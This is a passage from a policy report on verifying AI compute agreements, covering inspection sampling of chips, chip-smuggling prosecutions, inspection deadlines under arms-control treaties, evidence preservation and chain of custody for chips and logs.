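If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data center, which makes sampling attractive. A site with 10,000 chips and a site with 100,000 both need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of revealing that 1% of the chips are missing. But 1% of the larger site is 1,000 chips, enough for a substantial project elsewhere. If only 100 chips are missing from the larger site, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of revealing it, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

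Inspectors must also spread the sample across the hall's servers. AI chips often come eight to a server, and a smuggler is likely to remove whole servers. If inspectors save time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, they examine 304 chips but in effect make only 38 independent checks. Their chance of finding a 1% gap falls to about 32%.

Above all, the formula holds only if the operator moves no chips after the inspectors announce the sample. An operator that learns in the morning which 300 chips the inspectors want to see in the afternoon can fetch the missing ones from another site. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends random timing and short notice for this reason. Inspectors can reduce the risk further by drawing the sample after they arrive and walking straight to the racks.

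### Identifying the chips

At each selected rack, inspectors compare chip serial numbers with the inventory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) says that manufacturers often burn these numbers into the chips, so inspectors can read them both from the hardware and through software. A match is evidence that the operator has not secretly resold the chip, and it is much stronger evidence than a label on the outside of a server.

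In March 2026, American prosecutors described how smugglers can exploit such labels when they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia-equipped servers to China. They allege that the group had thousands of non-working replicas staged for inspection after the real servers had left, according to *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026). Surveillance video allegedly showed workers using hair dryers to move labels from real machines to the dummies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. A consultant to the company has pleaded guilty to his role in a server diversion scheme, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*.

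Inspectors who counted boxes and read stickers would have found nothing wrong, however many they checked. If a fraction f of the items are fake and inspectors recognize a fake with probability q, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ. With 1% fakes and a sample of 300, inspectors who recognize half the fakes they examine have about a 78% chance of finding one.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check their guides' credentials against the names submitted beforehand, look for tampering with labels, and physically test whether the equipment works. For stronger proof, inspectors can have a powered-on chip confirm its identity cryptographically. This takes longer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first.

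### Wiring, interviews and monitoring equipment

Inspectors can trace a cluster's cables to learn more about what it could do. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips that handle text requests need to send much less data to one another. A hall where fast links connect thousands of chips can therefore support a large training run, but the links do not show whether anyone has done one.

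Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing large training runs by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. An operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text requests and answers but not the updates needed to train across many pods. Inspectors could check the networking equipment without seeing any code, and the operator would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limits might also prevent some permitted work, such as generating video, and developers may find ways to train over slower connections. The operator could also rewire the data center after the visit unless someone was watching.

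Interviews can help inspectors interpret what they see. For example, inspectors can ask technicians separately when staff last rewired a hall and compare the answers with the maintenance log. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that regular in-person conversations could reach employees whose government or employer stops them from contacting inspectors. But staff at a rented data center may not know what the customer was training. The draft superintelligence treaty would also allow a researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, which could make it harder for the researcher to report that state's own violations.

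Before leaving, inspectors can install equipment to monitor the chips. Scher and Thiergart would prefer international inspectors to use their own cameras, pointed at the racks, to detect anyone removing, adding or modifying chips. For remote video inspections, Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera within view of another, so that anyone who covers one appears on the other. Together with seals and checks at the gates, cameras can provide evidence of whether a chip count remains accurate between visits, but they cannot show what the chips are computing.

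Inspectors might learn somewhat more from power meters. Training and inference can draw power in different patterns, but a government could disguise a training run as inference, for instance by slowing it by 20%. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could first review the code of a permitted program while measuring its power use. Later, the inspector would only need to check whether the readings still matched. This could limit how often inspectors see secret code, but the operator would have to show it at least once.

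### Working out what the chips computed

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100 chips and inspectors confirm that all of them are there. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak speed. At 40% of that speed, the cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The operator could have completed up to twelve such runs in a year, and counting the chips would not show how many it did.

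To rule out even one run of that size at this site, the operator would have to account for about 92% of the year's chip time. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a register of its jobs, and the verifier repeats some of them in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match, the verifier has evidence that the original chips did the declared work. Rival governments would find this method difficult to use because they would first need a data center that both trusted not to leak their code. Even if the accounting worked perfectly at one site, any unexplained hours there could have contributed to a run spread over several sites.

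Inspectors could learn more from a visit if the chips kept records of their activity. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine activity logs, but they think data center inspections will probably detect unauthorized training only if governments require chips with suitable logging. Even then, an operator might falsify the logs.

To make falsification harder, Shavit proposes building software into each chip that would pause it at random moments and record a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the two sides would check whether the declared training could have produced them. The inspectors would also examine each sampled chip for signs of tampering with the logging.

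The number of chips to inspect comes from rearranging the sampling formula:

n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − f)

Here p is the chance of detection that the inspectors want. f, which earlier stood for the share of missing chips, is now the share of chips used in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip recorded a fingerprint during the period. The full version also adjusts for repeated sampling during a long run. Shavit calculates that if a developer owns 100,000 H100s, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would require more than 24,000 inspections because it would use far fewer chips.

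Shavit estimates that a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. One inspector might manage 1,000, so the work would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate depends on logging software that current AI chips do not have. It also leaves out chips that owners use for other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell these jobs from training and would exempt some chips until researchers find one.

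### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Operators have legitimate reasons to worry that visitors might see customer data, trade secrets or military work. Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host hide secrets unrelated to the question being checked. Arms-control inspectors have worked with such rules for decades.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. The inspected country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to test samples only for banned chemicals and related substances, which keeps a company's other formulas secret. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. Countries that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol can also protect commercial secrets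 and information useful for building weapons, but they must still let the agency obtain credible evidence that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present.

Nuclear arms treaties also let inspectors count objects without seeing their design. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on a missile while the warheads stayed covered. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could station themselves outside certain former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, departing trucks.

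A data center could easily adopt some of these practices. The operator could cover screens and racks outside the sample, or remove the storage devices and send selected chips to a neutral site, as Shavit proposes. The draft treaty would forbid inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility. They could review training data only under supervision, and a log would record who had seen what.

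Managed access works less well for finding out what the chips computed. Inspectors can count covered warheads because a cover hides a warhead's design but not its presence. In a data center, the code, training data and weights are the operator's most valuable secrets, but they are also the best evidence of what it trained, so the operator cannot hide them without also hiding much of what inspectors need to see. Many proposals for AI therefore rely on methods that give inspectors a result without showing them the underlying code.

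### How the main proposals differ

Four proposals offer different ways of combining visits with other evidence.

| Proposal | Sites or activity covered | How inspectors would check use | What is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Data centers above agreed limits, and unauthorized training | Periodic, continuous or short-notice visits; logs, code and interviews | Some methods now; others need more research |
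| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | AI chips that could support large training runs | Records of chip time, repeated jobs and limits on network links | Chip counts within a year; most other methods need years of development |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Thousands of AI chips used for months | Six layers of technical and human evidence | Whistleblower programs and interviews first |
| The draft treaty, 2025 | Clusters larger than 16 H100s or equivalent | Continuous verification on site | Physical monitoring now; secure remote checks later |

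The 2024 overview by Wasil and colleagues mainly catalogs ten methods, from satellite images to visits. It helped later work by separating what governments can do alone from what requires the suspected country's permission or changes to chips. Scher and Thiergart look more closely at the difference between locating chips and checking their use. They think inspectors could start counting chips soon if governments agreed, and that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

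Baker and colleagues rely much less on visits. Their six layers are security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a failure in one would not defeat the whole system. The claim is ambitious, since their own list of unsolved problems includes building the traffic-reading devices and setting up computer clusters that both sides trust. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

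The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing. If nobody could verify what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The proposal cites a 2024 estimate that on-chip controls good enough to replace on-site inspectors would take two to five years to develop, and says there has been little progress since. As a precedent, it cites American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors. But those inspectors work for the American government, and a country would probably find foreign inspectors much harder to accept.

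The main disagreement is over how much secrecy countries should give up while the technology is immature. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to methods that could protect models, data and code. The draft treaty also tries to protect them, but openly accepts some risk of leaks in order to prevent superintelligence. Its very low threshold would also cover many more sites. The threshold is low because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would make unregistered clusters impractical for banned runs. However, the draft acknowledges that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

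The proposals differ less on readiness than the table might suggest, partly because some of the same people worked on several of them. Scher co-wrote the 2024 report and the draft treaty, and Peter Barnett worked on the treaty and the paper by Wasil and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues' judgment that the most demanding form of AI audit is not yet feasible. That form combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive testing of samples and constant monitoring for deception. Both judgments can be right, because counting an honest operator's chips is much easier than catching a government trying to deceive inspectors.

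### American checks on exported chips

The closest existing practice is the end-use check, in which officials from the exporting country visit a site to confirm that controlled goods are at the location stated in the export license and are being used as the license says. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for these checks on AI chips, and uses export control officers based at American embassies and consulates, agents who travel from the United States, and other embassy staff. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a similar State Department program for weapons, which carries out checks before the government grants a license, before shipment and after delivery.

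In a check before a sale, an officer asks whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. In a check after delivery, the officer looks for the goods, compares serial numbers and purchase records, and asks how the buyer uses the goods. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, who covered every kind of controlled product, not just chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that, as of July 2026, a small budget and outdated technology still made enforcement difficult. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to fully close the gap.

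The amount of equipment can be large for a staff of this size. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecution records that mention an inspection involving 2,107 servers. At eight chips per server, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. Checking a random sample would make such a visit manageable, but the officers would still need enough time and technical skill to tell a working server from a replica.

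The visits also require the host government to allow them and the company to let the officers in. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits there and its officials attend, so American officers cannot simply arrive at a suspicious warehouse. The United States can respond to a refusal by restricting exports to the company.

If Thailand and the operator in the Moonshot case had let American officers in, the officers could have checked whether the servers were present and matched the export records. They would still have needed the operator's and the customer's records to learn who had used the chips and for what.

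Avellar and Grunewald suggest two ways to extend the government's limited reach. BIS could accredit private auditors to inspect data centers, although no such accreditation system exists yet. It could also select chips at random from a new central registry and require their owners to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within a day or two. Officials would examine the chips there and return them, without having to enter the data center. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

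Removing a few chips should cause little disruption, since data centers already replace faulty ones. Staff at an American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips each year. If a selected chip arrived on time and passed examination, officials could be fairly confident that it had been nearby when they asked for it. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a swapped serial number. Officials would still have no record of what the chip had computed.

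## What is lost while inspectors wait for access

Access delay is the time between an authority's decision to look and the moment it can examine the site or the records. In that time, the authority may have to obtain legal power, get the host's consent, send inspectors and turn what they collect into usable data. The time before the decision, when nobody has noticed a problem, can cost just as much, so a realistic count includes it:

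total wait = noticing + authority + consent + travel + usable data

Some of these steps can overlap, as when inspectors book flights while lawyers draft a request. But a large training run can start and finish during a single slow step, and evidence of it can begin to disappear as soon as it ends.

### What can change during each step

A training run can finish before anyone suspects it. Wasil and colleagues say that verification should ideally give warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage. Kratsios made his allegation about Thailand five days after Moonshot unveiled K3. The main training run was already over, so even an immediate inspection could not have stopped it.

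The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers export controls on Russia and Belarus. It found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments for end-use checks, recorded the results and completed enforcement actions. If checks on AI chips have the same internal weaknesses, BIS may be slower to notice a problem and slower to act on it.

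While officials seek a warrant or a supervisor's approval, computer systems keep deleting old records. Amazon's cloud service, for example, keeps a searchable history of account activity for 90 days by default. K3's main run ended by July 17, so any records of it kept for 90 days would have expired by mid-October, weeks before Unemployment Labs published its analysis of the chips. The operator in Thailand may have kept its records for a longer or shorter time.

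Asking for consent adds another risk, because the host government may warn the operator. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up about one terabyte, and an operator could copy it to another country in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The original would stay in place, so finding it would not prove to inspectors that no copy existed elsewhere.

Chips are slow to move. A cluster of 100,000 chips, at eight per server, fills 12,500 servers, which can weigh 130 kilograms each. But a customer that rents its chips can end the contract while inspectors are traveling, and the provider may then wipe the storage for the next customer. Staff can also leave. The technician who last rewired the hall may be working for another company abroad by the time anyone wants to interview them.

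Inspectors who get in may still leave without usable data. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said that China's commerce ministry sometimes gave American officials only half a day to complete an end-use check, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). That may be enough time to read a sample of serial numbers, but not to copy much data. Copying a petabyte of logs and saved files over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than nine days.

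### How quickly a large run finishes

The formula for the number of chips in a training run can be rearranged to give its length:

duration = C ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 40% of peak. It would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. It would reach the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. With so little time to react, it makes sense that the draft relies more on continuous monitoring than on visits prompted by a suspicion.

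Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but larger clusters can do the same amount of work in days. For example, 100,000 chips need less than four days to do what 4,000 of the same chips do in 90. As clusters grow, a notice period that once left overseers time to intervene can become useless, even if the agreement stays the same.

Overseers often have more time than these figures suggest. Developers run smaller experiments before the main run, and afterwards they usually train the model further and test it before release. Real runs also take longer because faults interrupt them and many developers have far fewer chips. Inspectors who needed five days to get in could interrupt a run as long as K3's seems to have been, if someone noticed the run early.

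Even if inspectors gain access before training ends, they might not stop the operator from finishing the model. Developers regularly save intermediate versions of a model so that they don't lose the whole training run if a fault occurs. An operator that expects a visit could copy the latest version to another data center and continue training there.

### How existing deadlines compare

Nuclear inspectors can give very short notice. The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, allows "complementary access", meaning visits to look for undeclared nuclear material or resolve inconsistencies in a state's reports. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives the usual notice as at least 24 hours. Inspectors already at a site for certain other checks can ask to see any other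 place on it with two hours' notice. In exceptional circumstances they can give even less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host country may know about a challenge inspection for five days before inspectors enter the site. Under the treaty's verification annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they land. It then has up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site, and the two sides can spend another 72 hours negotiating the exact perimeter. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, which makes 120 hours in total if the host gets the minimum notice.

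The wait is much shorter at most sites that the host has already declared. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours, which cuts the maximum wait from 120 hours to 39. A register of AI clusters could save time in the same way, because nobody would have to argue about site boundaries. However, these deadlines remain untested. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

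The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation (*European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence*, 2023) gives a service provider 10 days to produce data, or 8 hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life.

Requests under mutual legal assistance treaties take far longer. President Obama's intelligence review group reported in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Requests to other countries may be faster or slower. If Thailand had taken ten months to answer a request American prosecutors sent on the day Kratsios spoke, the answer would have arrived in late May 2027.

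The United States has also set deadlines for end-use checks that a foreign government obstructs. Under a policy of October 7, 2022, if a check has not taken place within 60 days of the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which suspends license exceptions for exports to it. If the government still blocks the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the stricter Entity List, as Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains. Once the company is on the Entity List, exporters need a license to supply it with the goods the listing specifies.

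The last column of this table shows how much of the 29-day example run the cluster could complete in each period.

| Procedure | Time | Date of rule or estimate | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear complementary access | 24 hours; 2 hours if inspectors are already on site | 1997 | 3.5%; 0.3% |
| Chemical-weapons challenge inspection | Up to 120 hours | 1993 | 17% |
| EU production order | 10 days; 8 hours in an emergency | 2023 | 35%; 1.2% |
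| Blocked US end-use check | 60 days to the first listing process; about 120 to the second | 2022 | Two whole runs; four |
| Treaty request | About 10 months | 2013 | Ten whole runs |

These periods are not strictly comparable. The nuclear figures are the minimum notice that inspectors must normally give, while the chemical figure is the maximum time that a host may take. An EU order produces records but does not let anyone into a building. The American deadlines only determine when a company starts to pay for the delay, and do not secure access. None of the periods includes the time it takes to notice a problem.

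### Harm that late access can and cannot repair

Late access can still help establish who did what. American export rules require companies to keep transaction records for five years, so investigators who reach a data center a year late can still compare serial numbers with shipping documents. Prosecutors can then seek fines or prison sentences. Some technical evidence also lasts. For example, K3's weights still contained traces of the chip type about four months after its launch.

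A penalty cannot undo the training, though. Anyone may have downloaded K3, so a government could make Moonshot remove it from the company's own services but not from other people's computers. Inspectors who arrive late can do more if a developer has kept a dangerous model private, because they may still be able to have it deleted or locked away before release. But they would have to find every copy, and the engineers would still know how to train it again.

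How quickly regulators need access therefore varies greatly with their purpose. In an export fraud case, they may be able to wait several months if someone preserves the records. To stop a model before it is complete, they have to get through all five steps while the run is still going. If they notice the 29-day run on the tenth day and need five more days to get in, the run will be just over half finished by the time they have access.

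### Reasons to make inspectors wait

Some delay protects people from arbitrary searches. Under the U.S. Code, IAEA inspectors can make a complementary access visit in the United States only after the government has given written notice to the site's owner, operator or occupant. In its rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells sites to use the time before the visit to identify military technology and national security information, sometimes with help from an advance team of American officials. Data center operators would want time to prepare in similar ways, particularly if a foreign inspector might report what they saw to a competitor.

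Inspections can also be dangerous or disruptive. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to give inspectors a safety briefing before they enter. A data center is less hazardous than a chemical plant, but it has high-voltage equipment and sometimes fire-suppression gas that can displace oxygen. Someone who disconnects the wrong cable could interrupt services for customers who have nothing to do with the investigation. A false alarm could be expensive. If chips rent for $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for a day would cost $4.8 million.

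These are good reasons for hours or a few days of delay, but not for ten months. A review to prevent abuse can be quick. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council, a body of member states, has 12 hours to block a frivolous challenge inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority vote, and inspectors can prepare to travel during that time. Much of the wait after a treaty request comes from understaffed offices, translation and requests that officials send back for correction, none of which protects the operator's rights.

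### Preserving evidence while a request is pending

A preservation order requires a provider to keep specified data while an authority applies for permission to see it. The provider does not disclose anything yet, so authorities can justify such an order more easily than a search. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, a European Preservation Order lasts 60 days, and the authority can extend it by 30 more. If the authority confirms in that time that it has requested the data, the provider must keep the data for as long as necessary.

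The American equivalent, in the Stored Communications Act, lasts 90 days and can be renewed for another 90. A treaty request may take ten months, much longer than those 180 days, so a foreign government could lose the evidence while waiting for an answer unless American officials obtain a court order sooner or the provider agrees to keep the data longer.

A preservation order does not stop the run, and it cannot recover records that a provider has already deleted or never made. It also alerts the recipient to the investigation. An independent cloud company has little reason to help a customer destroy evidence, but a developer that runs its own data center may have a strong one. If separate companies hold the usage records and the experiment logs, investigators should approach the data center company first.

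Minimum retention rules preserve logs from the period before anyone suspects a violation. If authorities can also issue preservation orders, the minimum does not need to cover the entire wait for access. Suppose a regulator takes nine months to notice a violation and one week to issue an order. The logs then have to be kept for a little over nine months, even if the request for access takes another ten months. A duty to report incidents could help the regulator notice the violation sooner.

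The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs would be of little help to inspectors investigating how a model was trained, because they record how the finished system operates. A rule aimed at training could require data centers to record who rented how many chips and when. These records take up far less space than every saved version of a model or detailed readings from every chip.

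Retention rules can conflict with privacy. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep data on everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. A rule limited to large rentals of AI chips would affect far fewer people and reveal much less about their private lives, so it would probably have a better chance in court. The more serious weakness is that long retention does not stop operators from falsifying their logs.

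### Standing permission and short-notice visits

Governments can approve inspectors and issue their visas before a dispute begins. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists multiple-entry visas and a simpler procedure for approving inspectors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a process that takes no more than a month and produces visas valid for at least a year. An inspector who already has such a visa can travel as soon as a question arises.

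Officials can also travel with the people they may need to authorize. An agreement between the United States and Liberia lets officials from each country sail on the other's vessels in joint operations against illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*. A host country could similarly station an official with AI inspectors and give that official the power to approve a visit on the spot.

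Standing permission removes the wait for consent only as long as the host government keeps it in place. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA lost its short-notice access there. Governments may be most likely to withdraw permission when relations are poor, which is also when other countries most want to inspect.

What a short-notice visit can achieve depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Nobody can remove 12,500 servers in two hours, so the visit can reveal whether a large cluster exists. But two hours is enough time to copy a model or delete the logs. Uranium can leave particles on surfaces that nuclear inspectors can find long after someone has removed the material, whereas a carefully erased drive may contain nothing useful.

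The Chemical Weapons Convention partly compensates for its longer delays by requiring exit monitoring. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter and can examine departing vehicles, with limits to protect secrets. They cannot search people or personal cars leaving the site.

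At a data center, this procedure might catch a truck full of servers but would miss a storage drive in an employee's pocket and anything sent over a cable. An AI agreement would need to cover the network connections too, ideally from the moment the host learned of the visit. Recording how much data left the site, even without recording the contents, would help inspectors tell whether someone might have copied a large model, although an operator that had planned ahead could have copied it weeks earlier.

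### Treating silence as consent

Some governments have agreed that failing to answer a request to board a ship in time counts as permission. The State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) applies when an American crew in international waters suspects a ship from the islands of carrying weapons of mass destruction. The United States asks the islands' maritime authority for permission to board, and the authority must acknowledge the request immediately. If it has not replied four hours after that acknowledgment, the Americans may board and search the ship, inspect its documents and question the people on board.

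The agreements with Liberia and Panama set the limit at two hours, according to the Arms Control Association. Together with commitments from other governments, these two agreements and the one with the Marshall Islands covered more than half of the world's commercial fleet, according to the State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004). To protect shipowners, the Marshall Islands agreement requires both governments to have someone available at any time to answer requests, and it lets owners claim compensation if a search unduly delays an innocent ship.

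Deemed consent prevents stalling, but the Marshall Islands can still refuse within the four hours or decide to search the ship itself. Silence gives the Americans permission to search the ship, but not to detain it or its cargo. The four hours also begin only when the authority acknowledges the request. If the authority ignored its messages, it would break its duty to acknowledge them, but the four hours might never begin.

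Deemed consent could work for data centers on ships too, but governments are less likely to accept it for data centers on land, where foreign officials would be searching on another state's territory. A data embassy may be an exception. Estonia, for example, could agree to let Luxembourg's officials enter the embassy's server room in Luxembourg if Estonia did not answer an urgent request within a few hours.

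Other governments can also attach consequences to an outright refusal. Baker and colleagues note that they could presume a country that refuses to cooperate has broken the agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a violation. American policy on end-use checks penalizes the company instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a company may go on the Entity List because of circumstances outside its control, including a foreign government's sustained failure to allow a check. This is hard on a company willing to admit inspectors, but it gives the company a reason to press its government to allow checks.

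Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. After the policy began, BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, a law firm's note. The deadlines may have persuaded governments to allow more checks, although some of these might have gone ahead anyway. For AI training, 60 days is too long, because a developer with the example cluster could finish two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before BIS began the first listing. A deadline meant to interrupt a run would have to be hours or days long.

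## Chain of custody for chips and for records

Inspectors who enter a data center months after a suspected violation have to establish that the chips and logs they find are the ones they came to examine. They can do this with a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held an item and where. The record should cover a chip from the factory to the recycler, and a log or saved model from when a computer writes the file to when an outsider reads it.

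Chips and files need different protection. A chip can be in only one place at a time, so if it is running in Shenzhen, a visitor to the Singapore warehouse that is supposed to hold it can discover that it is missing. But copying a file removes nothing, and an altered file can look exactly like the original.

### From the factory to the recycler

Scher and Thiergart suggest first establishing where each chip is, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping it under watch. Few companies make AI chips, which makes production easier to monitor, but the supply chain widens quickly after that. According to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, American companies design the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, equipment makers build them into servers, and a network of resellers trades the servers.

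A chip changes hands several times during its life, and the records tend to get worse with each transfer.

| Transfer | Usual record | Who could falsify it | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory to server assembler | Production and test results, chip serial numbers, shipping notes | Factory staff who report working chips as faulty | Comparing the silicon used with the chips shipped and scrapped |
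| Assembler to distributor | List of the chips in each server, invoice, export declaration | A seller that misdescribes the goods or the buyer | Comparing the declaration with payments and with the assembler's list |
| Distributor to data center | Delivery receipt, buyer's statement of intended use | A front company, perhaps with the distributor's help | A visit soon after delivery to read the chips' own serial numbers |
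| Data center to second-hand buyer | A private sales contract | Either party | A register that holds the seller responsible until the buyer confirms receipt |
| Last owner to recycler | Certificate of destruction | The owner or the recycler | An independent witness, or the dead chip itself |

An authority can check each owner's records with simple bookkeeping:

unaccounted for = opening stock + received − sent on − destroyed − closing stock

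Suppose a data center starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, sells 500 and scraps 50. It should have 11,450 left. If inspectors find 11,200, then 250 are unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium, but they have to allow for measurement error. Chips can be counted exactly, so any discrepancy needs an explanation.

This is harder at the factory, where some chips always fail. TSMC prints chips on silicon discs called wafers, each with room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If a factory processed 10,000 wafers and its staff falsely reported 1% of the chips as faulty, about 6,000 working chips would be missing from the records of usable chips. That is at least twice as many as Moonshot probably used for K3's final training run. An outsider who saw only the totals could easily mistake the theft for a month with slightly more failures than usual, so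 someone independent would need to test the rejected chips or watch the factory destroy them.

Later in the chain, the seller's shipping note should match the buyer's receipt. But comparing them is a useful check only if the two companies have different interests, and in a smuggling scheme both may profit from the same false entry.

The manufacturer could act as a third party, since it hears from owners who want repairs or software updates. Jacobs reports that Nvidia argues diverted servers are often of limited use because they get no official support or updates. Withholding support makes smuggled chips less valuable, but it also gives their owners a reason not to contact Nvidia, so Nvidia is less likely to notice a serial number in the wrong country.

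### Identifiers, seals and random checks

Inspectors can use a serial number to identify a chip, but someone can copy the number onto another item. Stronger identification relies on a feature that even the manufacturer could not reproduce. In the late Cold War, American weapons laboratories developed a missile tag made of reflective particles scattered in clear resin. Inspectors could photograph the pattern lit from several angles and compare it with earlier photographs.

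Tiny variations in manufacturing make supposedly identical circuits behave slightly differently. Engineers can build in a circuit, called a physical unclonable function, whose output for a given input depends on these variations. The verifier records some inputs and outputs at the factory and tests the chip with the same inputs later. A replacement chip would produce different outputs. The method has to tolerate a few errors because temperature and age also affect the circuits, and it helps only if someone trustworthy recorded the outputs before the chip left the factory.

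Inspectors use seals to show whether anyone has opened something between checks. For decades, the IAEA has used one kind made of a wire loop whose ends meet inside a small metal cap. Each cap has its own pattern of marks inside, which the agency photographs before use. At a later visit, an inspector removes the seal and sends it to a laboratory, which compares the marks with the photograph. Some newer seals use a loop of optical fiber that inspectors can check on the spot.

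An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the container where the seal is attached. It does not show what was inside when the inspector attached the seal, or whether someone cut through the back of the container, so inspectors need to examine the contents before sealing and the whole container afterwards. They often combine seals with cameras, so that if a camera fails but the seal is intact, they may not have to measure everything again.

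Servers are awkward to seal because staff often have to open them. A site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, more than one a day, if it had the same 0.45% annual replacement rate as the American supercomputing center. Staff also have to replace fans, drives and power supplies. Inspectors could instead seal the rooms that hold spare and faulty chips, film the aisles and require a record of each replacement. Baker and colleagues include tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still need to design and manufacture.

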